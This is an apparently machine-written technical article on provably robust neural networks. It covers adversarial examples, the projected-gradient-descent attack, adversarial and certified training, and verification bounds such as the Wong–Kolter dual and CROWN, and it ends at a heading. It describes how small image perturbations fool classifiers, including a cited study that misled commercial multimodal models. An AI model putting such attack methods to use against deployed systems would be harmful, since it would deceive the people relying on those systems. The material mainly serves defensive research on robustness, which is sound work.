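# Provably robust deep learning and optimisation layers in neural networks

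## Adversarial examples and what a robustness certificate states

Provably robust deep learning is a branch of machine learning that pairs neural networks with mathematical proofs about how they respond to altered inputs. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training sets by reducing the network's errors on a collection of examples. Ordinary training produces networks that classify images very accurately, but a deliberately chosen change too small for a person to notice can make such a network wrong. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the systematic study of the problem to two independent groups that published in 2013. Biggio and colleagues treated it as a question of computer security, while Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers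 and gave it its name. The weakness persists in large commercial systems. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) misled GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, among others, with slightly altered images made with techniques about a decade old.

In a related line of work, one of the network's layers solves a constrained optimisation problem, such as finding the cheapest plan within certain limits, and passes the solution to the next layer. Zico Kolter's research group at Carnegie Mellon University worked on both subjects, which share a good deal of mathematics.

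### Scores, margins and small changes

A classifier takes an input x, which for an image is a long list of colour values, and computes a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the highest score minus the second highest, so a photograph that scores 9 for "frog", 5 for "deer" and less for every other class has a margin of 4. To change the prediction, an attacker has to reduce the margin to zero.

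The perturbation set is the set of altered inputs that the attacker may use. It is usually a norm ball around the original input. The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε contains every input in which no single value differs from the original by more than ε. The ℓ2 ball of radius ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, illustrates the difference. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in all, on a scale from 0 to 1. An ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 includes a picture in which one value has moved by half of its range. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 excludes that picture but includes one in which all 3,072 values have moved by 8/255, a change of Euclidean length 1.74. Neither ball contains most slightly rotated versions of the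 original photograph, which is one of the objections critics raise to norm balls.

Image files usually store a colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a radius of 8/255 means that a value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. LocusLab (2019), the blog of Kolter's group, demonstrates an attack within that limit on ResNet18, a standard network, using pictures from CIFAR-10. The attack computes the gradient, with respect to the picture, of the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient gives the direction in which to change each colour value to raise the loss. The attack moves every value by 2/255 in that direction, pulls back any value that has left the ball or the valid range, and repeats this twenty times. On a batch of fifty pictures, the loss rose from 0.23 to more than 11, and the network got all fifty wrong. Accuracy over the whole dataset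 fell from 95% to 0%, although the altered frog shown on the blog looks like the original.

The technique is called projected gradient descent (PGD). Random noise of the same size would have little effect. In an example from *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter's 2018 tutorial slides, a classifier labels a photograph "pig" with 91% confidence, then "airliner" with 99% after a noise pattern multiplied by 0.005 is added. Mądry and Kolter remark on the slide that the noise is not random. Brau and colleagues observe more generally that such perturbations are easy to compute but rarely occur by chance. A network can therefore score very well on an ordinary test set while the weakness goes undetected.

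### Training against attacks

The obvious remedy is to train on the altered pictures. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave this idea, adversarial training, the form in which most later work uses it. Write θ for the network's parameters, L for the loss, y for the correct label, δ for the change to the input and S for the set of permitted changes. Adversarial training then seeks

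min over θ of the average of { max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) },

where the average runs over the training examples. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, to find the most damaging permitted change. The outer minimum is the trainer's, to find parameters for which even that change does little damage. If one could solve the inner problem exactly, a small enough value would amount to a guarantee, because the loss would be small for every permitted change.

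Nobody can efficiently find the δ that maximises the loss of a deep network. The loss has many separate local maxima as a function of δ, and an attack that follows the gradient may not reach the highest one. For each of five examples from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball and found that the maxima it reached all had nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but conceded that their experiments do not rule out isolated maxima that are much higher.

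Adversarial training does not prove robustness, because the loss an attack reaches is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Training reduces this lower bound, but the worst-case loss may not fall. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) give a chain of inequalities in which the loss under attack is at most the true worst-case loss, which is at most a provable upper bound. Only the upper bound can support a guarantee, because the true worst-case loss cannot exceed it.

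Adversarial training has nonetheless held up well. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues and did not overturn its claims; they list its accuracy under attack as 47%. Many other defences supported only by tests did much worse. Athalye and colleagues completely broke six of the nine they examined from one 2018 conference and partly broke a seventh. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, later circumvented thirteen more, even though the designers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks tailored to the defence. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, had already concluded from earlier attacks and defences that only a guarantee would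 be enough, one that holds even against an attacker with full knowledge of the network.

### Certificates

A robustness certificate for an input is a proof that the network's top class keeps a positive margin over every other class at every point of the perturbation set. Producing one means showing that the smallest margin over the set is above zero, even though the set contains infinitely many points.

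For a linear classifier, this takes only simple arithmetic. Suppose there are two classes and two input values, a and b, and the margin of the first class is 2a − b. At a = 0.6 and b = 0.4 the margin is 0.8. If an attacker may change each value by up to 0.1, the worst change is to lower a and raise b by the full amount, which lowers the margin by 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 and leaves 0.5. The margin therefore stays positive and the prediction is safe throughout the ball. Because the margin falls by at most three times the radius, the prediction is safe for any radius below 0.8/3, or about 0.27. This calculation does not carry over to deep networks, because they apply nonlinear functions between their linear layers. The most common is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

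Brau and colleagues stress that being robust and having a certificate are different properties. A network may be hard to fool even if nobody can prove it. A linear classifier always yields a certificate, but if its margins are tiny, the certificates cover only tiny changes to the input and are of little use.

The literature therefore uses two measures of success. Empirical robustness is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under the attacks tried. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly with a certificate at the stated ε. The true figure, the share on which no permitted change can cause an error, is at most the first and at least the second, and stronger attacks or better proof methods can only narrow the gap. Melis and colleagues report both measures for two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The adversarially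 trained network classified 73.55% of unaltered images correctly and 41.99% under a standard battery of attacks. Its certified accuracy was about zero, an estimate based on ten images, none of which the verifier could settle within 1,000 seconds. The other network, whose training included a provable bound, classified 53.69% of unaltered images correctly, about twenty points fewer, but scored 36.69% under attack and 35.84% with a certificate. Its true figure is therefore known to within a percentage point, while that of the first network could be almost anything up to 42%.

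Both kinds of robustness come with some loss of accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that 98 robust CIFAR-10 models have an accuracy of about 87% on unaltered images and 53% on images altered within the same radius. The best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on unaltered images, though about a third of that gap disappears when the robust models are compared with ordinary models of matching design. Small differences in certified accuracy are also doubtful. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) finds that retraining a model with only the random starting point changed alters its certified robustness by more than most published improvements.

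A robustness certificate proves that a prediction is stable, but a stable prediction can be wrong. If a network misclassifies a picture of a frog as a deer, a certificate for that picture proves only that the network will still answer "deer" after any change to the pixels within the ball. A classifier that answers "frog" to every input has a certificate for every input at every radius, yet it is right only 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common. Certified accuracy accounts for this by counting only certified predictions that are also correct, which is possible because test images have labels. Inputs have no labels once a network is in use, so the user can prove that a prediction is stable but must rely on the test results to judge how likely it is to be correct.

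### Sound and complete verification

A verifier is a program that looks for these proofs. It is sound if it never declares a property proved when the property is false, and a certificate from an unsound verifier proves nothing. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Brau and colleagues cite a proof by Katz and colleagues that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Most verifiers that scale to larger networks therefore give up completeness, at least within the time they are given, and sometimes return "unknown".

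In a small example, LocusLab trained a network to separate twelve points in the plane into two classes, then ran a sound but incomplete verifier on the square around each point. The verifier proved eight of the squares safe. The boundary between the classes cut through three of the others, so no proof existed for them. The plot shows that the last square lay entirely on the correct side of the boundary, but the verifier still failed to prove it safe.

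A sound verifier may fail to certify a robust input, but it never certifies one that is not robust, so Wong and Kolter could also use theirs to screen new inputs for adversarial examples. If an attacker changes an image's predicted class by moving it no more than ε, the original image lies within ε of the altered one and has a different class. The verifier therefore cannot certify the altered image, and flags it. It flags every adversarial example within ε, but also some images that no one has altered.

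### Linear programmes and weak duality

The incomplete verifiers of Kolter's group rely on weak duality, a property of linear programmes. A linear programme minimises a weighted sum of unknowns, subject to limits on other weighted sums of them. Suppose a buyer needs quantities a and b, neither of them negative, and wants to minimise the cost 3a + 4b while meeting two requirements, a + b ≥ 10 and a + 2b ≥ 14. Any purchase that meets the requirements gives an upper bound on the lowest cost; buying 10 and 2, for instance, costs 38. Combining the requirements gives lower bounds. Three times the first gives 3a + 3b ≥ 30, and as b is not negative, 3a + 4b is at least 30 too. Twice the first plus the second gives 3a + 4b ≥ 34, which is the best possible bound because buying 6 and 4 costs exactly 34. Finding the best multipliers is itself a linear programme, called the dual. Multipliers are feasible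 if they are not negative and no coefficient in the combined requirement exceeds the matching coefficient in the cost. By weak duality, any feasible multipliers, even poor ones, give a valid lower bound on the original problem.

Verification seeks the minimum margin over all allowed perturbations. An attack finds one low value, but there may be lower ones. A feasible dual solution gives a lower bound on all of them, and if that bound is above zero, the input is certified. Any feasible multipliers give a valid bound, so there is no need to find the best ones or run a solver. Wong and Kolter used this fact. They replaced the network's ReLU activations with linear bounds, then obtained feasible multipliers from a single backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network, which they called the dual network.

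A quadratic programme keeps the linear limits but allows squares and products of the unknowns in the quantity to minimise. One example is finding the point nearest to a given one among all points that satisfy the limits. OptNet, an early optimisation layer, solves quadratic programmes inside a network.

### The two strands of Kolter's work

In his biography on the website of L4DC, a conference on learning and control, Zico Kolter writes that much of his group's work aims to make deep learning safer, more robust and easier to explain. He names two means: methods for "training provably robust deep learning systems", and the inclusion of more complex modules, "such as optimization solvers", in deep architectures. In 2021 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended $330,000 over three years for his research on adversarial robustness, as part of its work on risks from advanced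 AI.

Carnegie Mellon University's staff profile of Zico Kolter credits him with the first methods for building deep models with guaranteed robustness. Wong and Kolter write that Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang had released a method for training with certificates a few days before them, in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018), though it applied only to networks with one hidden layer, while theirs extended to deeper ones. The university describes the second strand, optimisation layers, as a way to embed hard constraints in AI models, which provides a different kind of guarantee. A constraint inside a layer restricts the layer's output for every input, whereas a robustness certificate compares the outputs for neighbouring inputs. A layer can therefore satisfy its constraint at each of two nearly identical images and still give quite different answers for them.

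## Bounding the worst case with a convex relaxation

A certificate requires a lower bound on the margin that holds at every point of the perturbation set. To obtain one, Wong and Kolter replace the set of scores that the network can produce with a larger set of a simpler shape, then minimise the margin over the larger set. This minimum cannot be higher than the minimum over the original set, so if it is above zero, the input is safe.

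Their method applies to networks that alternate linear layers with ReLUs. A linear layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, W, and adds a list of constants, b. Each ReLU takes one of the resulting numbers, h, and returns z = max(h, 0). Here, a neuron means one ReLU together with its h and z. The inputs in the ball of radius ε produce a set of final scores that Wong and Kolter call the adversarial polytope. If the network were a single linear layer, this set would be convex, meaning that it would contain the whole line segment between any two of its points, and its lowest margin would be easy to find. ReLUs can make the set non-convex, and no fast general method exists for finding the lowest margin in that case.

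### From intervals to triangles

The crudest way to enlarge the set is interval arithmetic. It computes a lowest and a highest value for every number in the network, layer by layer, and lets each number vary within its interval independently of the others. Suppose that the margin of some small network is

1.5 − relu(x) − relu(−x),

where the input x may be anything from −1 to 1. Each of the two ReLUs returns a value between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives a lowest margin of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which proves nothing. But x and −x cannot both be positive, so the two ReLUs can never both return 1. Their sum is simply the absolute value of x, and the true minimum of the margin is 0.5.

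Wong and Kolter's relaxation preserves the connection between each ReLU and its input. Suppose that h lies between a lower limit ℓ and an upper limit u. If ℓ is at least zero, the ReLU changes nothing and z = h. If u is at most zero, z = 0. In both cases the neuron is stable and behaves linearly, so there is nothing to approximate. An unstable neuron is one with ℓ below zero and u above it. For these, Wong and Kolter replace the equation z = max(h, 0) with three inequalities:

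z ≥ 0,  z ≥ h,  z ≤ u(h − ℓ)/(u − ℓ).

On a graph of z against h, the inequalities enclose a triangle with corners at (ℓ, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Two of its sides are the ReLU itself, and the third is the straight line joining the ReLU's end points. No smaller convex set contains the ReLU's graph. In the example, both neurons have ℓ = −1 and u = 1, so the third inequality gives relu(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and relu(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two inequalities cancels x and shows that relu(x) + relu(−x) is at most 1. The margin is therefore at least 0.5, which is the true minimum.

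### The linear programme and its dual

After this replacement, every condition on the network's numbers is a linear equation or inequality, so minimising the correct class's score minus a rival class's score is a linear programme. A ten-class problem needs nine of these programmes, one for each rival. If all nine minima are positive, the input has a certificate.

Solving these programmes directly is too slow, since each has a variable for every neuron and training would require fresh solutions for every image at every step. Wong and Kolter therefore rely on weak duality, which needs only feasible multipliers. Here, multipliers are feasible if the combined constraints cancel every intermediate number in the network and leave a bound that depends on the input alone. The cancelling can start at the output and work backwards. At each stage, the method has a list of coefficients, a, that bounds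 the margin below by a weighted sum of the current layer's numbers plus a constant. It updates them as follows:

- At a linear layer, it multiplies the coefficients by the transpose of W and adds a · b to the constant. This step is exact.
- At a stable neuron, it keeps the coefficient if the neuron is always on and sets it to zero if the neuron is always off.
- At an unstable neuron with a negative coefficient, the margin is lowest when z is large, so the method uses the triangle's upper side. It multiplies the coefficient by u/(u − ℓ) and adds −a·uℓ/(u − ℓ), a negative number, to the constant.
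- At an unstable neuron with a positive coefficient, the margin is lowest when z is small. Mixing the two lower inequalities gives z ≥ αh for any α between 0 and 1, and the method multiplies the coefficient by α.

When the pass reaches the input, it has produced a linear function that lies below the margin throughout the ball. The minimum of this function over an ℓ∞ ball around x is

a · x − ε‖a‖₁ + d,

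where d is the accumulated constant and ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. For an ℓ2 ball, the Euclidean length of a takes the place of ‖a‖₁. Wong and Kolter, who write the same pass with the signs reversed, observe that it closely resembles backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in training. This is why they call it a dual network.

In the example, the pass starts with a coefficient of −1 on each ReLU and a constant of 1.5. Both coefficients are negative and both neurons have u/(u − ℓ) = 1/2, so each coefficient becomes −1/2 and each neuron subtracts 1/2 from the constant. The linear layer before the ReLUs sends x to one neuron and −x to the other, so the coefficient of x is −1/2 + 1/2 = 0, and the bound is the remaining constant, 0.5, as before.

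Every choice of the slopes α gives a valid bound, and optimising over them would give the best bound this dual can provide. Wong and Kolter fix α = u/(u − ℓ), the slope of the upper side. Each unstable neuron then multiplies its coefficient by the same factor whether the coefficient is positive or negative, so the coefficients transform linearly and the method can process many lists of them together as a matrix.

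The fixed slope can give a looser bound than interval arithmetic. If the margin is 0.25 + relu(x), again with x between −1 and 1, the fixed slope of 1/2 gives relu(x) ≥ x/2 and a bound of 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. A slope of 0 gives relu(x) ≥ 0 and the correct minimum, 0.25, as does interval arithmetic.

### Finding the limits ℓ and u

The triangles depend on limits for every neuron, which the method also has to compute. In the first hidden layer, each h is a linear function of the input, so its exact range is its value at the centre of the ball, plus or minus ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For the second hidden layer, Wong and Kolter treat each neuron as if it were the network's output and run the backward pass through the first layer's triangles. One pass bounds h from below, and another with the starting sign reversed bounds it from above. These limits define the second layer's triangles,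 which the method uses to compute the third layer's limits, and so on.

Looseness in the limits accumulates from layer to layer. A wide interval for h makes a large triangle, which widens the intervals in later layers and may make stable neurons look unstable. Wong and Kolter compared their limits with interval arithmetic on a random network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons. As the input varied within a small ball, one of the network's outputs ranged from 1.81 to 1.85. Their outer set matched this range closely, while interval arithmetic gave a range from −11.68 to 13.47. At larger radii, where more neurons were unstable, their bound also became much weaker.

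Finding the limits takes more computation than any other part of the method. It requires one pass for every input coordinate, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, and another for every unstable neuron in the hidden layers. Wong and Kolter called this completely infeasible for ImageNet, whose images are much larger.

### What the first experiments proved

The bound is a differentiable function of the weights, so Wong and Kolter could train networks to improve it by minimising the highest loss that the relaxation allows for each training example. They did this on four datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing in the same format), HAR (smartphone sensor readings labelled with the wearer's activity) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The table gives error rates on test data. The last column is the share of test inputs that lack a certificate for the correct class, which is an upper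 bound on the error rate under any attack within the ball.

| Dataset | ε | Training | Error on unaltered inputs | Error under PGD | Proved bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | standard | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | robust | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | standard | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | robust | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
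| HAR | 0.05 | standard | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
| HAR | 0.05 | robust | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | standard | 16.01% | 83.43% | 100% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | robust | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

The true worst-case error lies between the last two columns. The gap between them is small for the robust networks, at less than half a percentage point on HAR, under two points on MNIST and about seven on SVHN. For three of the four standard networks, the method could not certify any correct predictions. Standard networks are easy to attack at these radii, as the PGD column shows, but the bound is also looser on them. Robust training left few unstable neurons in the MNIST network, and since stable neurons need no approximation, the triangles could add little error. Robust training also reduced accuracy on unaltered inputs, most visibly on Fashion-MNIST, where the error more than doubled.

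These results were for small networks. The MNIST classifier had two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position in the picture, followed by two ordinary linear layers. Training it took about five hours on one graphics processor, between a hundred and a thousand times as long as standard training. In 2018, Wong and Kolter nevertheless believed it was by far the largest network with a proof of this kind. The only comparable guarantee for MNIST at the same radius came from Raghunathan and colleagues, who had proved a bound of 35% for a network with one hidden layer.

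The table also shows how often the detector described earlier, which flags every input without a certificate for its predicted class, would raise a false alarm. In the robust MNIST network, 5.82% of unaltered test images lack a certificate for the correct class, including the 1.80% that the network misclassifies. Some of the misclassified images may have a certificate for the wrong class, so the false alarm rate is between 4.02% and 5.82%. On Fashion-MNIST the rate is at least 12.8%. With the standard MNIST network, the detector would be useless even though it would catch every adversarial example, because it would flag almost every image.

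One can also search for the largest radius ε at which the bound stays positive. Wong and Kolter did this for each MNIST test image in five or six steps of Newton's method, a standard way of solving equations numerically. For correctly classified images, the certified radius was around 0.007 in the standard network and 0.1 in the robust one, which was trained with a radius of 0.1.

### Larger networks

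To handle bigger networks, the method had to cover designs other than a plain chain of layers, and the computation it required had to stop growing with the square of the number of hidden neurons. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) made both changes.

They derived a separate dual for each type of operation and showed how to combine these duals automatically, much as software for training networks assembles gradients. This extended the method to other activation functions and to residual networks, in which some connections skip layers. In the dual, these skip connections run backwards.

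Computing the sum ‖a‖₁ exactly requires every entry of a, for every neuron whose limits the method needs. To reduce this computation during training, Wong and colleagues estimated the sum with random numbers from the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. If one multiplies each entry of a by an independent Cauchy number and adds up the products, the median absolute value of the total is ‖a‖₁, so the median over a few dozen random draws is a good estimate. The network can process the random numbers directly, without computing a explicitly, and the amount of computation then grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. On MNIST, ten draws were enough to match training with the exact bound, and each pass through the data took less than a minute. An estimate can be too low, so it cannot support a proof, but they needed it only for training and could compute the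 exact bound when testing the finished network.

They also trained cascades of networks, in which each network handles only the inputs that the earlier ones could not certify. They did this to compensate for robust training, which penalises large weights so heavily that many filters shrink to zero and much of the network goes unused.

At ε = 0.1 on MNIST, the proved error fell from 5.8% to 3.7% with a single larger network and to 3.1% with a cascade. On CIFAR-10, the best earlier bound at ε = 2/255 was 80%. A residual network with more than 100,000 hidden neurons reduced it to 46.1%, and a cascade reduced it to 36.4%, though the cascade raised the error on unaltered images from 31.7% to 35.9%. At ε = 8/255, the radius common in tests of attacks, the single residual network had a proved error of 78.2% and misclassified 71.3% of unaltered images. By 2026, the certified network of Melis and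 colleagues, described earlier, had lowered these figures to about 64% and 46%. Wong and colleagues acknowledged that their paper was about scaling but went no further than CIFAR-10.

### CROWN and the choice of slope

Several other groups arrived at nearly the same calculation without duality. They drew one straight line above each ReLU and one below it, then substituted these lines backwards through the network until the output had a linear bound in terms of the input. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that this substitution is the same algorithm as Wong and Kolter's dual pass. The versions differ only in the slope of the lower line. Fast-Lin uses the slope of the upper line, as Wong and Kolter do, while CROWN chooses a slope for each neuron according to its limits. If many neurons in a network resemble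 the relu(x) in the second example above, the choice of slope can determine whether a proof succeeds.

A later version, α-CROWN, searches for good slopes. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes the steps. A quick pass with interval arithmetic first identifies neurons that are certainly stable. Ordinary CROWN then tightens the limits of the rest and supplies starting values for their slopes. Finally, the program repeatedly computes the bound, differentiates it with respect to the slopes and adjusts them, resetting any that leave the range from 0 to 1. Every slope in that range gives a valid bound, so the result is valid even though the search may not find the best slopes. The program optimises the slopes for an output's lower and upper bounds separately, because the best slopes for each may differ.

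Verifiers thus still use interval arithmetic as a fast first step, but rely mainly on linear bounds after that. According to LeCates and Wu, α-CROWN underlies the top two programs in each of the last two editions of VNN-COMP, an international competition for neural network verifiers. One of them, α,β-CROWN, combines it with branch and bound, which systematically divides the problem into smaller cases. The same bounds apply well beyond image classifiers. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use them for any function built from supported elementary operations, such as the combined behaviour of a neural controller and the machine it steers. To prove that such a system settles down, for instance, they show that an energy-like quantity falls at every step from every state in a given region. The region replaces the norm ball, and the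 quantity's decrease the margin.

### The single-neuron barrier

Better slopes tighten the bound, but at most to the optimum of the linear programme with triangles. Salman and colleagues proved that this limit applies to every method that relaxes each neuron separately as a function of its own h. Even the dual of the original problem, in which the ReLUs are still exact, has the same optimum as that linear programme, so it doesn't give a tighter bound.

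It was still unclear how far the quickly computed bounds fell short of the relaxation's exact solution. If the gap was large, better algorithms could still prove much more. Salman and colleagues therefore solved the linear programmes exactly, including those for the limits of every neuron, on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time.

The exact solutions helped only a little. On an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, adversarially trained at ε = 0.1, PGD caused errors on 15.9% of test images. Wong and Kolter's quick bound put the error at no more than 71.3%, and the exact linear programme lowered that bound to 61.6%. A complete verifier with an hour per image proved that the true error was at most 34.4%, so most of the remaining gap came from the triangles themselves. Salman and colleagues found similar results when they looked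 for the largest safe radius around individual MNIST images. For networks with standard or adversarial training, the smallest radius at which PGD found an adversarial example was 1.5 to 5 times the radius these methods certified.

The triangle relaxation is too loose to give exact bounds even for a function as simple as the maximum of two numbers. A network can compute max(x₁, x₂) as x₂ + relu(x₁ − x₂). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the output cannot exceed 1. But the ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 1, and when x₁ and x₂ are both 1 that input is 0, where the triangle allows the ReLU to be as high as 0.5. The relaxation therefore permits an output of 1.5, as *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) points out. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves that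 no ReLU network can compute this function in a way that lets a single-neuron relaxation bound it exactly.

### Ways past the barrier

One response to the barrier still relaxes one neuron at a time but uses more information about its inputs. The triangle relates z only to h, the total that enters the ReLU. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) relates z to the separate numbers that add up to h. For the maximum function, its formula gives two new inequalities, relu(x₁ − x₂) ≤ x₁ and relu(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding x₂ to both sides of the second gives max(x₁, x₂) ≤ 1, the exact answer. A neuron with many inputs may need exponentially many such inequalities, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues showed how to find the most useful one in time proportional to the number of inputs. Their faster algorithm, which substitutes lines backwards much as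 CROWN does, certified more images than solving the triangle linear programme exactly. The barrier of Salman and colleagues therefore applies to relaxations that use only h, and "single-neuron" is a slightly misleading name for it.

Another approach is semidefinite programming, which generalises linear programming by allowing the unknowns to form a matrix that must have no negative eigenvalues. One can write a ReLU exactly as z ≥ 0, z ≥ h and z(z − h) = 0, since the last condition forces z to equal either 0 or h. The relaxation replaces products such as z·h with entries of the matrix. These include products of different neurons' values, so the relaxation keeps some of the dependence between neurons in the same layer. In *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) used this approach to extend their earlier method from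 one hidden layer to ReLU networks of any depth. They obtained useful guarantees for three networks that had not been trained with this relaxation in mind, the kind of network on which the triangle does worst. Neither relaxation is always better. Salman and colleagues note that the triangle is tighter when a layer has only one neuron, and that it was unclear how to extend the semidefinite method to activations other than the ReLU.

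Neurons can also be relaxed jointly in groups, but Mao and colleagues proved that no group size removes the barrier altogether. Their example has two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and a first layer with two neurons. The neurons return (2, 0) for the input (−1, −1) and (0, 2) for the input (−1, 1). Any convex set that contains these two outputs also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), although no input produces it. The rest of the network adds up the distances of the two values from 1. The smallest sum over the outputs that the first layer can produce is 1, but the sum at (1, 1) is 0. A relaxation that handles one layer at a time therefore cannot prove a lower bound above 0, even if it treats all the neurons in each layer together as tightly as possible.

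Relaxing several layers together eliminates this error, but inserting layers that merely copy their input brings it back. Mao and colleagues, who checked all their proofs in the proof assistant Lean, concluded that if each relaxation covers only a fixed fraction of a network's layers, the error can be arbitrarily large for some networks, however close that fraction is to the whole. Relaxing the whole network at once would be exact, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues point out that finding the tightest such relaxation is no easier than the original verification problem. Mao and colleagues also show that dividing the set of inputs into suitable pieces makes joint relaxations exact, so they recommend using convex relaxations as one component of a complete verifier.

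All of these results concern exactness or the worst possible network, whereas a certificate requires only that the bound on one particular margin stay above zero. Salman and colleagues similarly noted that their own barrier may not matter if training can produce networks on which the relaxation is accurate. Their experiments support this. They used Wong and Kolter's method to train a network of the same design as the one above, at the same radius. The complete verifier established that its true worst-case error was 14.5%. The quick bound proved that this error was at most 18.3%, compared with 71.3% for the network with adversarial training. Its error on unaltered images was 4.1%, about twice that of a network with standard training. At ε = 0.3 the quick bound was still within seven percentage points of the true worst-case error, but the network misclassified 39% of unaltered images. A tighter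 relaxation does not always produce a better network. Salman and colleagues cite work from 2018 in which carefully tuned training with plain interval arithmetic achieved the best certified accuracy of its time.

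## Training a network so that its robustness can be proved

Ordinary training produces a network that is neither robust nor easy to verify. It raises the correct class's score on the training images but does not limit how quickly that score falls as the pixels change. Attacks at the usual perturbation radii therefore succeed on most images, and each success rules out a proof of robustness for that image.

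Adversarial training makes attacks much harder but hardly helps a verifier prove robustness. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) gave a complete verifier up to 600 seconds for each of 500 test images. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 73.26% under attack at ε = 2/255, but the verifier could certify only 1.2% of the images. At 8/255 it certified none. The best result was 17.4%, at a radius of 1/255 on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

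The bounds are loose on such networks partly because they miss cancellations between inputs. Suppose a neuron has 100 incoming weights, half of them 0.1 and half −0.1. If all its inputs rise by the same amount, the contributions cancel and the neuron's value does not change. Interval arithmetic treats the inputs as independent, so it adds the sizes of the weights and makes the neuron's interval ten times as wide as those of its inputs. Six such layers can widen an interval by a factor of a million. Linear relaxations track some of the cancellation but lose accuracy at every unstable neuron.

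Certified training puts the verifier's bound into the loss. For each training image, the program computes a lower bound on the correct class's margin over every rival, then calculates the usual loss as if these bounds were the network's actual margins. With two classes and a margin m, the usual loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). An image with a margin of 4 has a loss of 0.02, so ordinary training has little left to improve. If the proved lower bound on that margin is −2, the certified loss is 2.13, and training keeps adjusting the weights to raise the bound. It can do so by increasing the margin itself, shrinking weights that widen the intervals, or moving neurons away from zero so that they become stable. This makes the finished network easier to verify and harder to attack.

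### Interval training and the gradual increase of ε

Interval arithmetic gives the cheapest bound. If the numbers entering a linear layer have intervals with centres μ and half-widths r, the numbers leaving it have

centres Wμ + b and half-widths |W| r,

where |W| is the weight matrix with every entry made positive. A ReLU then acts separately on the two ends of each interval. The method, interval bound propagation (IBP), thus needs only two matrix multiplications per layer, where an ordinary pass needs one.

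At the start of training the intervals are so wide that the certified loss gives little useful guidance. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the solution that Gowal and colleagues introduced with the method. Training may begin with a few passes through the data on the ordinary loss. The radius then rises slowly from zero to its final value, originally over hundreds of passes, while a weight κ falls from 1 to 0 in the combined loss

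κ · L_clean + (1 − κ) · L_ver.

Here L_clean is the loss on the unaltered image and L_ver is the certified loss. At a radius of zero the intervals have no width, so the two losses are equal. Each small increase in the radius widens the intervals, but the network's weights have already adapted to a slightly smaller radius. Later researchers shortened the schedule by choosing starting weights for which the intervals grow at a constant rate from layer to layer, and by penalising weights that make this rate vary.

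Many of them also dropped κ as unnecessary. Kaulen and colleagues searched automatically through 300 combinations of settings for each method and benchmark, and concluded that this was a mistake. Interval training worked better when the ordinary loss kept more weight for longer. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, one published network from 2021 had a clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) of 66.84% and a certified accuracy of 52.85%. Retuning all the method's settings raised these to 71.40% and 55.54%.

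### Why looser bounds can train better networks

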